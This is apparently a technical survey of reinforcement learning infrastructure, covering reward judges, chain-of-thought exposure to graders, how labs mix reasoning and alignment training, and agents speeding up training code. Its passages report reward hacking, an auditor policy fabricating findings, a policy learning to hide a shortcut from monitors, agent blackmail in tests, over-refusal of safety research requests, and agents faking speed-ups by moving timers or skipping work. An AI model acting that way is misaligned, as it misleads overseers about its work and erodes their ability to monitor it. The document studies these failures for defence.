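Developers often split the judge's task into separate criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the software combines the verdicts using weights. Good properties have positive weights and bad ones have negative weights. The paper follows the convention of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, which amounts to

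$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a user describes chest pain. Advising urgent care is worth 5 points, asking when the pain began is worth 3, and recommending a drug without knowing the patient's history costs 4. An answer that advises urgent care but also recommends a drug gets (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. If the judge overlooks the drug, the reward jumps to 0.625. When the judge rules on each criterion separately, 1,024 answers with ten criteria each require 10,240 verdicts.

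How long judging takes depends heavily on where the judge runs. In *RollPacker*'s experiment, a 7-billion-parameter judge on the team's own GPUs took 7% of the step time. *Silence the Judge* (2026) reports that scoring with GPT-4o over the internet took 58–63% of the training time. The service accepted two requests per second, so submitting 1,024 answers takes more than eight minutes, and each reply took one to two minutes. An inference engine on the developer's own machines can't shorten this queue. The team's alternative, which scores answers from the policy's internal representations, made training about twice as fast, but the baseline was unusually slow. A simple answer checker would also have avoided the wait for the grade-school problems in the test.

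A judge with its own GPUs leaves much of their capacity unused, because answers reach it in small batches. Gao and colleagues found that the compute units of such a GPU were busy only about 22.6% of the time. RollPacker therefore runs the judge on the same GPUs as the policy, keeps most of the judge's layers in main memory and loads them as needed. It also scores each answer as soon as it is complete. Together with the adaptive limits for code, these changes raised the system's speed-up over veRL from 1.30× to 2.01× for a 7-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 8,000 tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, the increase was only from 2.21× to 2.48×. Faster scoring matters most when answers are short, because less of the scoring can then overlap with generation.

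A fast judge is of little use if the policy learns to fool it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded investigations according to how concerning the findings were, and the policy learned to manufacture alarming findings. They then planted a behaviour in each target and gave a yes-or-no reward, and the policy learned to announce conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to fool. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. Comparing investigations probably takes more compute than scoring them one at a time, since the judge has to read two long transcripts for each verdict.

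### Human labels and the work before a run

People can't score answers fast enough to keep up with a sizable training run. The preference stage of *Rufus-Air* produces 3,840 answers per round. At one minute per answer, scoring a round would take 64 hours of work, so a team of ten would need most of a working day before the learner could make its next update. Developers therefore collect human judgments in advance and use a reward model or AI judge to apply them.

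For an alignment run, this preparation starts with written rules on, for example, when a question about medicines deserves a full answer and when it suggests an intention to harm. The team then gathers prompts that cover easy and borderline cases, has people compare answers, and trains a reward model or writes the judge's prompt. Before the run, the team should compare the scorer with human labels that weren't used to build it. This check needs many labels. If the scorer agrees with people on about 75% of 400 comparisons, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes 1,600 comparisons.

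Some teams check a judge only against a stronger judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* does this with a "golden" verifier, which also evaluates the trained policy. The paper cautions that agreement between the two doesn't show that either is correct. If both score confident answers higher, for instance, they can agree perfectly and still reward wrong answers.

Zeng and colleagues prepared the verifier for their coding pipeline in the same way, but with test results instead of human opinions. They started with 3,700 software problems whose solutions could be checked by tests. A stronger model investigated and judged attempts at these problems, and the team kept only the investigations whose verdicts matched the test results. They trained the verifier on those and checked it on 776 further attempts. They then used it to select the best 4,000 of 16,000 rollouts for supervised fine-tuning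 before the reinforcement learning. A machine supplied every correct label, so more hardware could have produced the labels faster. But labels for helpfulness or harm have to come from people at some point, even if a model later generates more of them.

Finding out what to reward can take longer than labelling. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its practice in an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. After earlier tests showed that models acting as agents might resort to blackmail, the company took several months to develop remedies. In another case, models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. The team traced this to an imbalance between existing training datasets and corrected it without training on such requests. The company also keeps its main monitoring and audits out of training so they can still serve as independent tests.

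Reasoning training also needs people. Before training, Anthropic checks its training environments for rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It found and fixed many problems this way but missed some. Human review is also limited during training. In its work on monitoring reasoning models, OpenAI pointed out that nobody can realistically check more than 10,000 lines of complex code by hand.

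### What the scorer is allowed to read

When several kinds of training share the software that passes rollouts to scorers, one mistake in that software can affect all of them. An important example concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of cheating or harmful intentions. This evidence is less reliable if the model has a reason to make its reasoning look good.

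OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives initial guidelines for documenting the safety of large reinforcement learning runs. The recommended practices include hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Suppose the policy writes four answers that all pass their tests by the same shortcut, and it admits this in its reasoning for one of them. A grader that sees only the answers gives each a 1, so all four advantages are zero. If the grader also sees the reasoning and gives the rollout with the admission a 0, that rollout's advantage is −1.73, and the learner makes all its tokens less likely, including the admission. The other three, which used the shortcut without mentioning it, each get +0.58, so the policy learns to hide the shortcut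 rather than avoid it.

Developers can easily score a model's reasoning along with its answer by mistake. OpenRLHF, for example, passes the full text of each answer to the user's reward function, so a developer who trains a reasoning model has to remove the reasoning before a judge reads it. A program that extracts only the final number returns the same reward with or without the reasoning, but any sentence in the reasoning can change the score from a reward model or an AI judge.

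Anthropic disclosed in the April update that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases, preference models also received the reasoning. The error had already affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed the models' reasoning.

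In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research organization Redwood Research describes two earlier exposures of model reasoning during training at Anthropic. One affected less than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, near the end of training. The other, with Claude Opus 4, seems to have happened because it was unclear whether avoiding the practice was a priority. Redwood guesses that many groups built environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It also praises OpenAI for apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of training.

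Some of OpenAI's graders, however, also had access to the reasoning of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account of the problem. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI found the problem by building a tool that detects such exposure and scanning past runs. It then tested whether access to the reasoning had changed the graders' scores and whether the models had become harder to monitor, and found no clear effect of either kind.

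Redwood's reviewer mostly accepted this and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. If the policy mentioned a harmful goal in one of every 1,000 affected rollouts, and the grader marked down only those, the policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal while average scores barely moved. OpenAI's comparison of graders was too coarse to rule out a small effect, and a small effect can add up over a huge run. The reviewer considered this kind of suppression plausible but unlikely, at about 3%.

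Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it. The reviewer notes that rewards for the final answer can also change how a model reasons, and that a model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit its habits. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) likewise reports that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The paper treats this control as an imperfect sign that the model is becoming harder to monitor.

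Accidental exposure is easy to check for. Redwood suggests inspecting the exact input to the scorer in 100 random rollouts. If 8% of rollouts were affected, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be about 0.02%. That chance would rise to 22% if 1.5% were affected and 99% if 0.01% were, so rare exposure calls for an automated test. Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a rollout and scoring it again. If the reward changes by more than the scorer's usual random variation, the scorer is using the reasoning. The developers of a shared library could build in this test and run it on every scorer, whether a user is training for mathematics or for safety.

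## How developers combine reasoning and alignment training

DeepSeek, Z.ai, NVIDIA and Reflection all describe training models for both reasoning and alignment. Some did one after the other, some mixed both kinds of prompts in one run, and some trained separate specialist models and then merged them. Several used more than one of these methods for the same model.

### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards for 400 steps

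DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an early documented case of combining reasoning and alignment training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of post-training. The developers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. They then applied reinforcement learning on reasoning, followed by a second round of fine-tuning that added writing and other general tasks. In the last stage, they used reinforcement learning to train the model for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

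The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, but the team added general instructions and preference rewards only in the final 400. It used rules to score the mathematics, code and logic problems, and reward models to score the general requests. The team kept this phase short because it found that training longer with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, a form of over-optimization.

Two reward models supplied the preference signal. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The helpfulness model evaluated only the final answer, while the safety model also evaluated the reasoning, which OpenAI's 2026 guidelines advise against.

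After each stage, the team tested the model on AIME, a mathematics contest, and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming. They also used AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, in which a language model compares chat answers.

| Test | After first fine-tuning | After reasoning stage | After second fine-tuning | After last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
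| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The reasoning stage raised the mathematics score by 15 points and had little effect on chat. The last stage raised scores on the two chat tests, which don't measure safety, and had little effect on mathematics. The preference rewards are the likely cause of the chat gains, although the table doesn't separate the effect of the final 400 steps from that of the 1,300 before them. The ArenaHard gain probably overstates the improvement, because the earlier DeepSeek model had compared the training pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the reward model learned to judge in much the same way as the test.

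Other developers soon followed this recipe. Lambert lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among those that mirrored it.

### Separate stages on one system

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a model that went through three stages of reinforcement learning, all on the slime framework.

The first stage trained reasoning on a roughly equal mix of mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, with a right-or-wrong reward. The second trained agents on software repair, terminal tasks and web search, including more than 10,000 software environments. The third, called general RL, rewarded factual accuracy, an empathetic and natural style, and quality in tasks such as writing and translation. Only part of the third stage is alignment training in the sense used here, because a factual error reflects a lack of knowledge as much as a failure to please the user.

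The general stage combined rules, reward models and AI judges to score answers. Rules are precise but cover few aspects of an answer. Reward models score more consistently than AI judges but are easier to fool. The team also used answers written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on generated answers tended to make the policy wordy and formulaic.

A single version of the framework handled all of this. For agent training, each type of task ran as its own service, with its own rollout and reward code, and a central program decided how many rollouts to request from each. The developers chose different modes for different stages, using only fresh answers for reasoning training and running agent training asynchronously.

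NVIDIA also used separate stages for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The model trained first on many kinds of checkable tasks together, then on software engineering, and finally on human preferences. Software engineering got its own stage because its rollouts were much slower and longer and would have held up the shorter tasks, so the split between the first two stages was unrelated to alignment.

A sequence of stages has a known weakness, which is that each one can damage what the model learned before. GLM-5's developers repaired such losses with a final stage of on-policy distillation. In this method, the policy, now called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

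$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.75, the advantage is +0.41 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.25, the advantage is −0.69. The teachers for GLM-5 were the final checkpoints from earlier stages, and each supervised the student on prompts from its own training set.

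Distillation changes only the scoring step of the training loop, where the teacher replaces the verifier or reward model. The policy also needs to generate just one answer per prompt, compared with 32 in GLM-5's reasoning stage, because the advantage no longer depends on comparing a group of answers.

### One run with mixed rewards

DeepSeek merged the stages for its next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage of GRPO that covers reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment. The developers chose this because training in several stages often makes a model forget earlier skills. For reasoning and agent tasks, the reward is based on rules that check for correct results, with adjustments for length and for keeping to one language. For general requests, an AI judge scores responses using criteria written for each prompt.

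Settings can vary within a single run. DeepSeek's team found that different subjects worked best with different KL penalties, and that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none. The team also trained a version called Speciale on reasoning data alone, with a weaker penalty on length. A developer can therefore drop alignment from a mixed reinforcement learning run by changing the data and a few settings.

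Within six months, NVIDIA changed its arrangement and trained Super, the larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on checkable tasks and human preferences together. The software sends each answer to the matching verifier or reward model. This stage had 120 updates of 8,192 answers each, or about 983,000 answers in total. The maximum answer length started at 80,000 tokens and later rose to 128,000.

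There is little evidence that mixing reasoning and alignment training works better than doing them in sequence. DeepSeek and Z.ai agree that training in sequence causes forgetting, but DeepSeek solved the problem by merging the stages and Z.ai by adding distillation at the end. Neither seems to have published a test of both solutions on the same model. NVIDIA's experience with training on software engineering tasks also suggests a drawback of mixing, because slow rollouts can hold up fast ones whatever their purpose.

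### Specialists merged into one model

A developer can also train several specialist models from the same starting point and combine their abilities in one model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, specialists in six areas, including mathematics and agentic coding, generated data to train the final model before its mixed reinforcement learning run. Models trained on this data performed slightly worse than the specialists, and the later reinforcement learning closed the gap.

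Several 2026 models instead use on-policy distillation to merge specialists, with a different specialist as the teacher for each kind of prompt. None of the specialists has to be trained for alignment. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, all trained with verifiable rewards. Each had 250 billion parameters, so they could not all fit on the GPUs together. The software kept one on the GPUs and the rest in ordinary memory, and grouped the work by teacher to reduce swapping.

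NVIDIA's Super had an alignment teacher, trained mainly on human preferences. The developers first retrained the reward model to reason more briefly before giving a score. They report that this change and faster token prediction sped up the training substantially. They then merged the teachers in two stages on 128 machines with GB200 processors. The table shows how they divided the prompts among the teachers.

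| Teacher | Stage 1: 30 steps, 512 prompts each | Stage 2: 40 steps, 1,024 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 35% | none |
| Reasoning | 25% | none |
| Alignment | 20% | 30% |
| Using tools on images | 15% | 20% |
| Reasoning about images | none | 20% |
| Video | none | 20% |
| Copy of the student from the start of the stage | 5% | 10% |

Chat quality improved more slowly than reasoning and agent skills, so alignment got a larger share of the second stage. That stage dropped the reasoning and agent teachers because some skills peak after a few steps of distillation and then decline. A frozen copy of the student replaced them on their prompts to limit the student's drift from what it had already learned.

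### Beam's alignment teacher

The American company Reflection gives the fullest account of alignment training inside a large reinforcement learning system in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report describes an open model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Reflection trained two teachers from the same checkpoint: an agentic teacher for coding, mathematics, science and search, and an alignment teacher for safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness.

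The alignment teacher trained on short conversations and also on Reflection's general tool-use tasks, which the agentic teacher's reinforcement learning did not include. The tool-use tasks with several user messages averaged around 13 turns and 30 tool calls per episode. Other tasks required the policy to answer questions about up to 40 documents. Programs scored some of the work, for example by checking whether an answer obeyed a length limit, and judges scored the rest.

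These tasks affected each other. Some tool-use tasks had a simulated user who held back information, so the policy had to ask for it. The policy then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection's team added two graders to the helpfulness reward, one penalizing unnecessary content and the other penalizing withheld answers, and the needless questions became less common.

Another reward trained the policy to decline factual questions it would probably get wrong. A correct answer earned 1, declining to answer earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. If the policy has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ on average, so it should answer only when $p$ is above 0.5. At first the policy almost never declined, so reinforcement learning had almost no such responses to reward. The team began instead with supervised fine-tuning on examples, and in two thirds of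 them the response declined to answer.

Reflection's researchers give a formula for why such a start helps. If a share $\pi$ of rollouts shows some behaviour, its log-odds $L=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ change during training at a rate of about

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $g$ is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour in half of the rollouts has $\pi(1-\pi)=0.25$, while one in 1% of them has about 0.01. With the same advantage, the rare behaviour changes about 25 times as slowly. By the same formula, reinforcement learning would be slow to remove a rare harmful behaviour, even with a grader that always catches it.

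A related equation for the reward itself predicted fairly well how much each part of the reward would improve. With its constant fitted to one run, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results across 318 runs, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best result in several attempts.

Reflection had the same problem as DeepSeek when training on preferences. Under its first recipe, conversation quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. With a second recipe, which used a stronger judge and better comparison answers, quality levelled off early. A third, which fixed the remaining exploits, improved the model throughout training. People then preferred Beam's answers to those of GLM-5.2, a later version of GLM-5, in 56.3% of comparisons, close to the 56.5% that the automated test had predicted.

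With a better scorer, preference training can therefore be worth running past 400 steps, but Reflection needed people to keep its scorer reliable. Every two weeks, it collected new human judgments on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of answers, and it recalibrated its judges as the policy changed. It also kept its alignment runs short so that people could check the model between them.

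### Merging Beam's two teachers

The merger reused the asynchronous reinforcement learning software, including its code for generating rollouts and copying weights. Each step used 512 tasks, with eight rollouts per task. The agentic teacher supervised mathematics, code and search, and the alignment teacher supervised conversation, knowledge calibration, model identity and safety. For instruction following and long documents, the software picked one of the two teachers at random for every rollout.

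Beam's method compares the student with the teacher on every possible next token, while GLM-5's compares them only on the token that the student sampled. Beam's method also makes stale rollouts less of a problem, because the learner uses the current student's probabilities. If these have come to match the teacher's since the rollout was generated, the update is zero, though the text that the student is continuing may still be out of date.

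The merged model kept most of both teachers' abilities. It solved 81.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.6% for the agentic teacher, and scored 40.2% on DeepSWE, a harder coding test where that teacher scored 43.4%. On an instruction-following test, it scored 79.3%, compared with 77.3% for the alignment teacher. Distillation needed a good starting point, so the team first fine-tuned the student on data from both teachers. This fine-tuning alone was not enough to match them.

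A model could score well on reasoning and alignment separately but still behave like one teacher or the other depending on the prompt. Reflection's team tested for this by placing hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations. The models still reasoned well, but they sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment teacher would. The test covered conversational habits. The same fault would be more serious if a model followed its safety training in chats but not in coding tasks.

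### How much computing goes to alignment

None of these developers appears to have published what share of its reinforcement learning compute went to alignment. The closest available figures are numbers of training steps or prompts.

| Model | Software | Published size of training | Closest figure for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | in-house | 1,700 steps in the last stage | preference rewards in 400 of them |
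| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not named | "thousands of steps" | none found |
| GLM-5 | slime | 32 answers per prompt in reasoning; batches of 1,024 in distillation | none found |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | NeMo-RL | 120 joint updates, then specialists and 70 distillation steps | 27% of distillation prompts, by arithmetic |
| Beam | in-house, with Ray and SGLang | over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs | none for the whole; about 3% of one RL mixture for knowledge calibration |

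For DeepSeek-R1, 24% is best read as an upper limit on the share of preference training in the last stage, because the steps that used preference rewards also included reasoning problems. If the batch size stayed at the 512 answers of the earlier reasoning stage, those 400 steps covered about 205,000 answers in total. Preference training must be a smaller share of all the model's reinforcement learning, because the reasoning stage had no preference rewards.

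NVIDIA's 27% is the alignment teacher's share of prompts in the merger only, where it supervised 3,072 of 15,360 prompts in the first stage and 12,288 of 40,960 in the second. If each prompt got one answer, the merger used about 56,000 answers, far fewer than the 983,000 in the joint stage. The split between checkable tasks and preferences in the joint stage isn't known.

A share of prompts is also a poor guide to a share of compute. Suppose that 20% of prompts are for alignment, with answers of 3,000 tokens, and the rest have answers of 12,000. Alignment then accounts for about 6% of the generated tokens. If all answers were equally long, it would account for 20%. (These lengths are illustrative.)

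*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives a rare account of GPU time at each stage of developing a family of language models. Reinforcement learning took about 1.41 million GPU-hours. The final runs used 115,000 of these, or 8%, and experiments and other development runs used the rest. The paper reports generation and learning separately, but it doesn't divide the time between reasoning and alignment. In the final run of the 32-billion-parameter model, generation took 68,500 GPU-hours and learning took 27,400, and the learner spent about three quarters of its time waiting for rollouts.

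The balance seems to have been different at Reflection. Twelve production jobs accounted for more than 80 million of Beam's roughly 100 million rollouts, and the rest included both test runs and the merger. But this count covers one four-week campaign, while the GPU-hours cover development more broadly. If alignment needs many short runs with human checks in between, as it did for Beam, its share of development could differ greatly from its share of the final run.

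## What AI agents have achieved in speeding up the software

The four-week campaign behind Beam used about 10,500 GPUs, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours. Software that ran 1.10 times as fast would have saved about 640,000 of those hours. AI agents, which are language models that edit code, run it and act on the results, can now often find speedups of that size in the software that trains and serves models. But most of the evidence comes from serving models or from training without rollouts, and little of it comes from reinforcement learning.

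### RSIBench-Infra: 20 tasks with eight hours for each

*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can speed up complete systems rather than single pieces of code. Sixteen of its tasks involve inference, such as serving a language model or generating video, and four involve training. The largest tasks use 32 processors. Each task starts from a working system based on an official recipe, and the agent has eight hours to make it faster. The agent may change anything from the launch settings to the kernels (the small programs that run on the GPU), but it may not change the training objective or reduce the required work. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), by contrast, agents choose the training recipe themselves.

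The agent submits its changes as a single package. One job installs the package on a clean copy of the system, and a separate job, which never loads the agent's code, checks the quality of the output and measures the speed. This keeps the agent's code away from the timer and the scoring scripts. A language model also reviews the changes for shortcuts that work only on the test.

Across seven agents, 86 of 130 scored results (66%) were more than 1.10 times as fast as the original system and passed the quality check.

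| Model | Tasks scored | Above 1.10× | Median speed-up | Average working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 16 | 1.33× | 3 h 36 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 8 | 1.34× | 3 h 25 min |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 14 | 1.28× | 5 h 26 min |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 20 | 14 | 1.21× | 6 h 53 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20 | 12 | 1.28× | 6 h 29 min |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 12 | 1.13× | 5 h 9 min |
| Seed Evolving | 20 | 10 | 1.09× | 5 h 42 min |

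OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a median speedup of 1.33×, so it typically cut the time for the same work by a quarter. Some gains were much larger, such as Claude's 6.1× speedup of a model that generates text by diffusion rather than one token at a time. Each agent tried each task only once, so small differences between the agents mean little.

Claude has scores for only ten tasks because Anthropic's service ended the other runs with a warning about a possible breach of its safety policy. In June, Anthropic had limited Claude's help with frontier model development, including distributed training infrastructure, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic revised its account of these limits within two days, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). The limits may explain why the runs ended, but Wu and colleagues don't make that connection, and Claude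 did complete two of the four training tasks.

The results also do not show whether the work needs an agent. In *InferenceBench*, agents given two hours and one H100 GPU made the serving of a language model up to 8.08 times as fast as a plain PyTorch program. But the project page, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Inference Optimization by AI Agents*, reports that a simple automated search over the settings of existing inference engines did better in the same time. The agents knew the relevant techniques but were poor at running experiments consistently and keeping the best result. Wu and colleagues gave their agents more time and freedom but did not compare them with such a search.

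### The four training tasks

All four training tasks follow veRL recipes, though two of them, text GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, run through another library, SkyRL. The table shows each system's speed before the agents changed it. Wu and colleagues estimated the hardware limit by simulating how fast the same chips could do the same work, given their arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

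| Task | Policy and GPUs | Work per step | Time per step | Share of the estimated limit | Most a perfect program could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text GRPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B; 8 H20s | 4,096 answers to maths problems | 10.2 min | 36% | 2.7× |
| GRPO with images | Qwen3-VL-8B; 8 H20s | 2,560 answers to geometry problems | 13.3 min | 61% | 1.6× |
| On-policy distillation | Qwen3-8B, with a 32B teacher; 16 H20s | 128 answers to maths problems | 67 s | 68% | 1.5× |
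| Supervised fine-tuning | MiMo-7B; 8 H20s | 64 maths examples | 2.4 s | 66% | 1.5× |

Text GRPO has the most room for improvement, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning software is generally less efficient. Distillation and GRPO with images also generate rollouts, and they started about as close to the limit as supervised fine-tuning did. Text GRPO is the only one of the four to train a mixture-of-experts model, which may explain part of the gap.

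The inference tasks started much further from the limit, at a median of about 20%, so agents had more room to improve them. The overall success rate of 66% therefore probably overstates how well agents did on the training tasks.

The paper gives no separate success rate for training, but its counts set bounds. The agents made 26 scored submissions on the training tasks. Seven submissions that changed how training uses memory exceeded 1.10×, so at least seven succeeded. Three failed to pass the quality check, and six others that changed how many tokens the GPU processes at once gained 10% or less, so at most 17 succeeded. The success rate was therefore between 27% and 65% for training, compared with 66% to 76% for inference. (This assumes that both kinds of change occur only in training tasks, as their definitions suggest.)

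The quality check for training compares numbers from the changed learner with those from the original. For text GRPO, it replays two stored batches of rollouts, which takes 64 updates. At every update, the loss must stay within 2% of the original and the gradient norm within 15%. The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes with the parameters. GRPO with images has a stricter check that also covers the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues tested the checks on deliberately broken runs, including some that skipped updates or used the wrong learning rate.

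These checks don't test the behaviour of the trained model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a system can pass without evidence that longer training would converge or that the model would do well on new problems. The stored rollouts also test only the learner, not the generation of answers. If an agent sped up the inference engine by using less exact arithmetic, the mismatch between engine and learner would grow but the replayed loss would stay the same, so only the reviewing model could detect the problem.

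All four training tasks use mathematics, and both GRPO tasks reward correct answers. None of the four uses a reward model, an AI judge or a safety rule. The agents couldn't have made scoring faster, because the evaluators' own program computed the rewards.

### Which changes went with success

Wu and colleagues also recorded what each submission changed. The table gives ten of their categories.

| Change | Submissions | Above 1.10× | Share |
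|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix kernels tuned to the task | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Speculative decoding | 23 | 22 | 96% |
| A different attention program | 17 | 16 | 94% |
| Compiling or recording GPU operations in advance | 35 | 31 | 89% |
| More or better-used cache memory | 39 | 31 | 79% |
| Merging several operations into one kernel | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Less delay on the CPU | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| Memory use during training | 14 | 7 | 50% |
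| Communication between processors | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Number of tokens processed at once in training | 7 | 1 | 14% |

Speculative decoding has produced some of the best results, but it needs spare GPU capacity to check drafts, and the tests left plenty of capacity free. The text-serving tests ran at most four requests at a time, and some ran only one. Rollout workers generate so few answers at once only near the end of a batch, so the results apply best to that stage.

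The three lowest rates belong to changes that matter for training or for systems with many processors. Some of the memory changes were sensible. Claude stored some intermediate results instead of recomputing them, and Kimi kept the reference model's parameters on the GPU. But half of these submissions fell short of a 10% gain or failed a check. Changing the number of tokens per pass rarely helped, perhaps because the official recipes already used reasonable values.

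These rates don't show which change an agent should try next. Most submissions combined several changes, so a useless change could be credited with a gain that another one produced. The tasks also had different starting points. Memory changes in training started from systems that already ran at 36–68% of the estimated limit, while speculative decoding often started from systems at 20% or less.

The reviewers found no new optimization in 26 submissions, yet seven of these still scored above 1.10×. The scores compare each submission with a fixed baseline measured earlier, which may have been slower than the system the agent received. Without those seven submissions, the overall success rate would be 61%.

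### InfraRSI: larger gains on training without rollouts

In *Command Once, and Self-Evolve* (Tian, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a program called InfraRSI directs a language model's attempts to speed up training. It first fixes the rules and measures how much step times vary by chance. It then tries combinations of settings and code changes, using every result, including crashes, to predict the time and memory the next combination will need. Finally, it reruns the best candidate and the original, one after the other.

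InfraRSI achieved a geometric mean speed-up of 1.83× on four workloads. The table also shows each workload's model FLOPs utilization, the share of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed that it used.

| Model | GPUs | Speed-up | Utilization before | Utilization after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 H100s | 1.73× | 25.3% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | 8 H200s | 2.75× | 6.4% | 17.6% |
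| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 H200s | 1.55× | 29.3% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 16 H100s | 1.51× | 8.7% | 13.2% |

InfraRSI describes none of its four workloads as reinforcement learning. It requires the same data at every update, which rules out fresh rollouts. The timed work consists of loading data, computing gradients, updating the model and exchanging results between GPUs. Gains in these steps could speed up the learner, but they are not evidence of faster generation, scoring or weight synchronization.

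The Gemma result accounts for much of the average speedup. The geometric mean for the other three workloads is 1.59×. The Gemma result also shows why agents that try one change at a time can miss large gains. Turning off recomputation, which saves memory but requires extra arithmetic, exceeded the available memory by 18 GiB. Compiling the model made the program hang because of a conflict with some existing kernels. Disabling those kernels removed the conflict and freed 14 GiB, and the three changes worked together. A new attention kernel helped bring the total speedup to 2.75×. Two other coding agents, tested under the same rules, stopped at about 1.3×.

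The speed-ups that the language model predicted for its own proposals correlated negatively with the measured ones. For Gemma, it predicted a 2% gain from compilation, but the measured gain was 55%. Such an agent therefore needs fast, reliable tests as much as it needs knowledge of programming.

Both mixture-of-experts models started with far lower utilization than the other two, which fits the low starting point of the text GRPO task in *RSIBench-Infra*. This suggests that how much agents can gain depends on the type of model as well as the use of rollouts.

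The effect of a change also depends on the type of GPU. Tian and colleagues report that splitting an 8-billion-parameter model's layers across two GPUs sped up training by 24% on H20s but slowed it by 4% on H100s. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. All of Wu and colleagues' GPU tasks use H20s, so a developer with H100s can't assume the agents' changes would work equally well on them.

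### How agents produce false speed-ups

A program can also appear faster because it does less work or measures its time differently. Tian and colleagues found several examples in the work of coding agents.

| What the agent changed | Why the run looked faster | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective batch size | Each update processed less data | Counting the tokens per update |
| Timing of some parameter updates | Part of the work fell outside the timed period | Reading the code |
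| Number format | Arithmetic was cheaper but broke the rules on precision | Reading the code |
| Point at which the program logs its time | The reported time left out part of the step | Comparison with an independent clock |
| Calculation of the loss | The faster version made training worse | Comparison of the losses |

The postponed updates were especially hard to find. The same change hid an error in loading a kernel, and the run was still marked valid. InfraRSI's automatic checks counted the optimizer's steps and found nothing wrong, and only a review of the source code exposed the problem.

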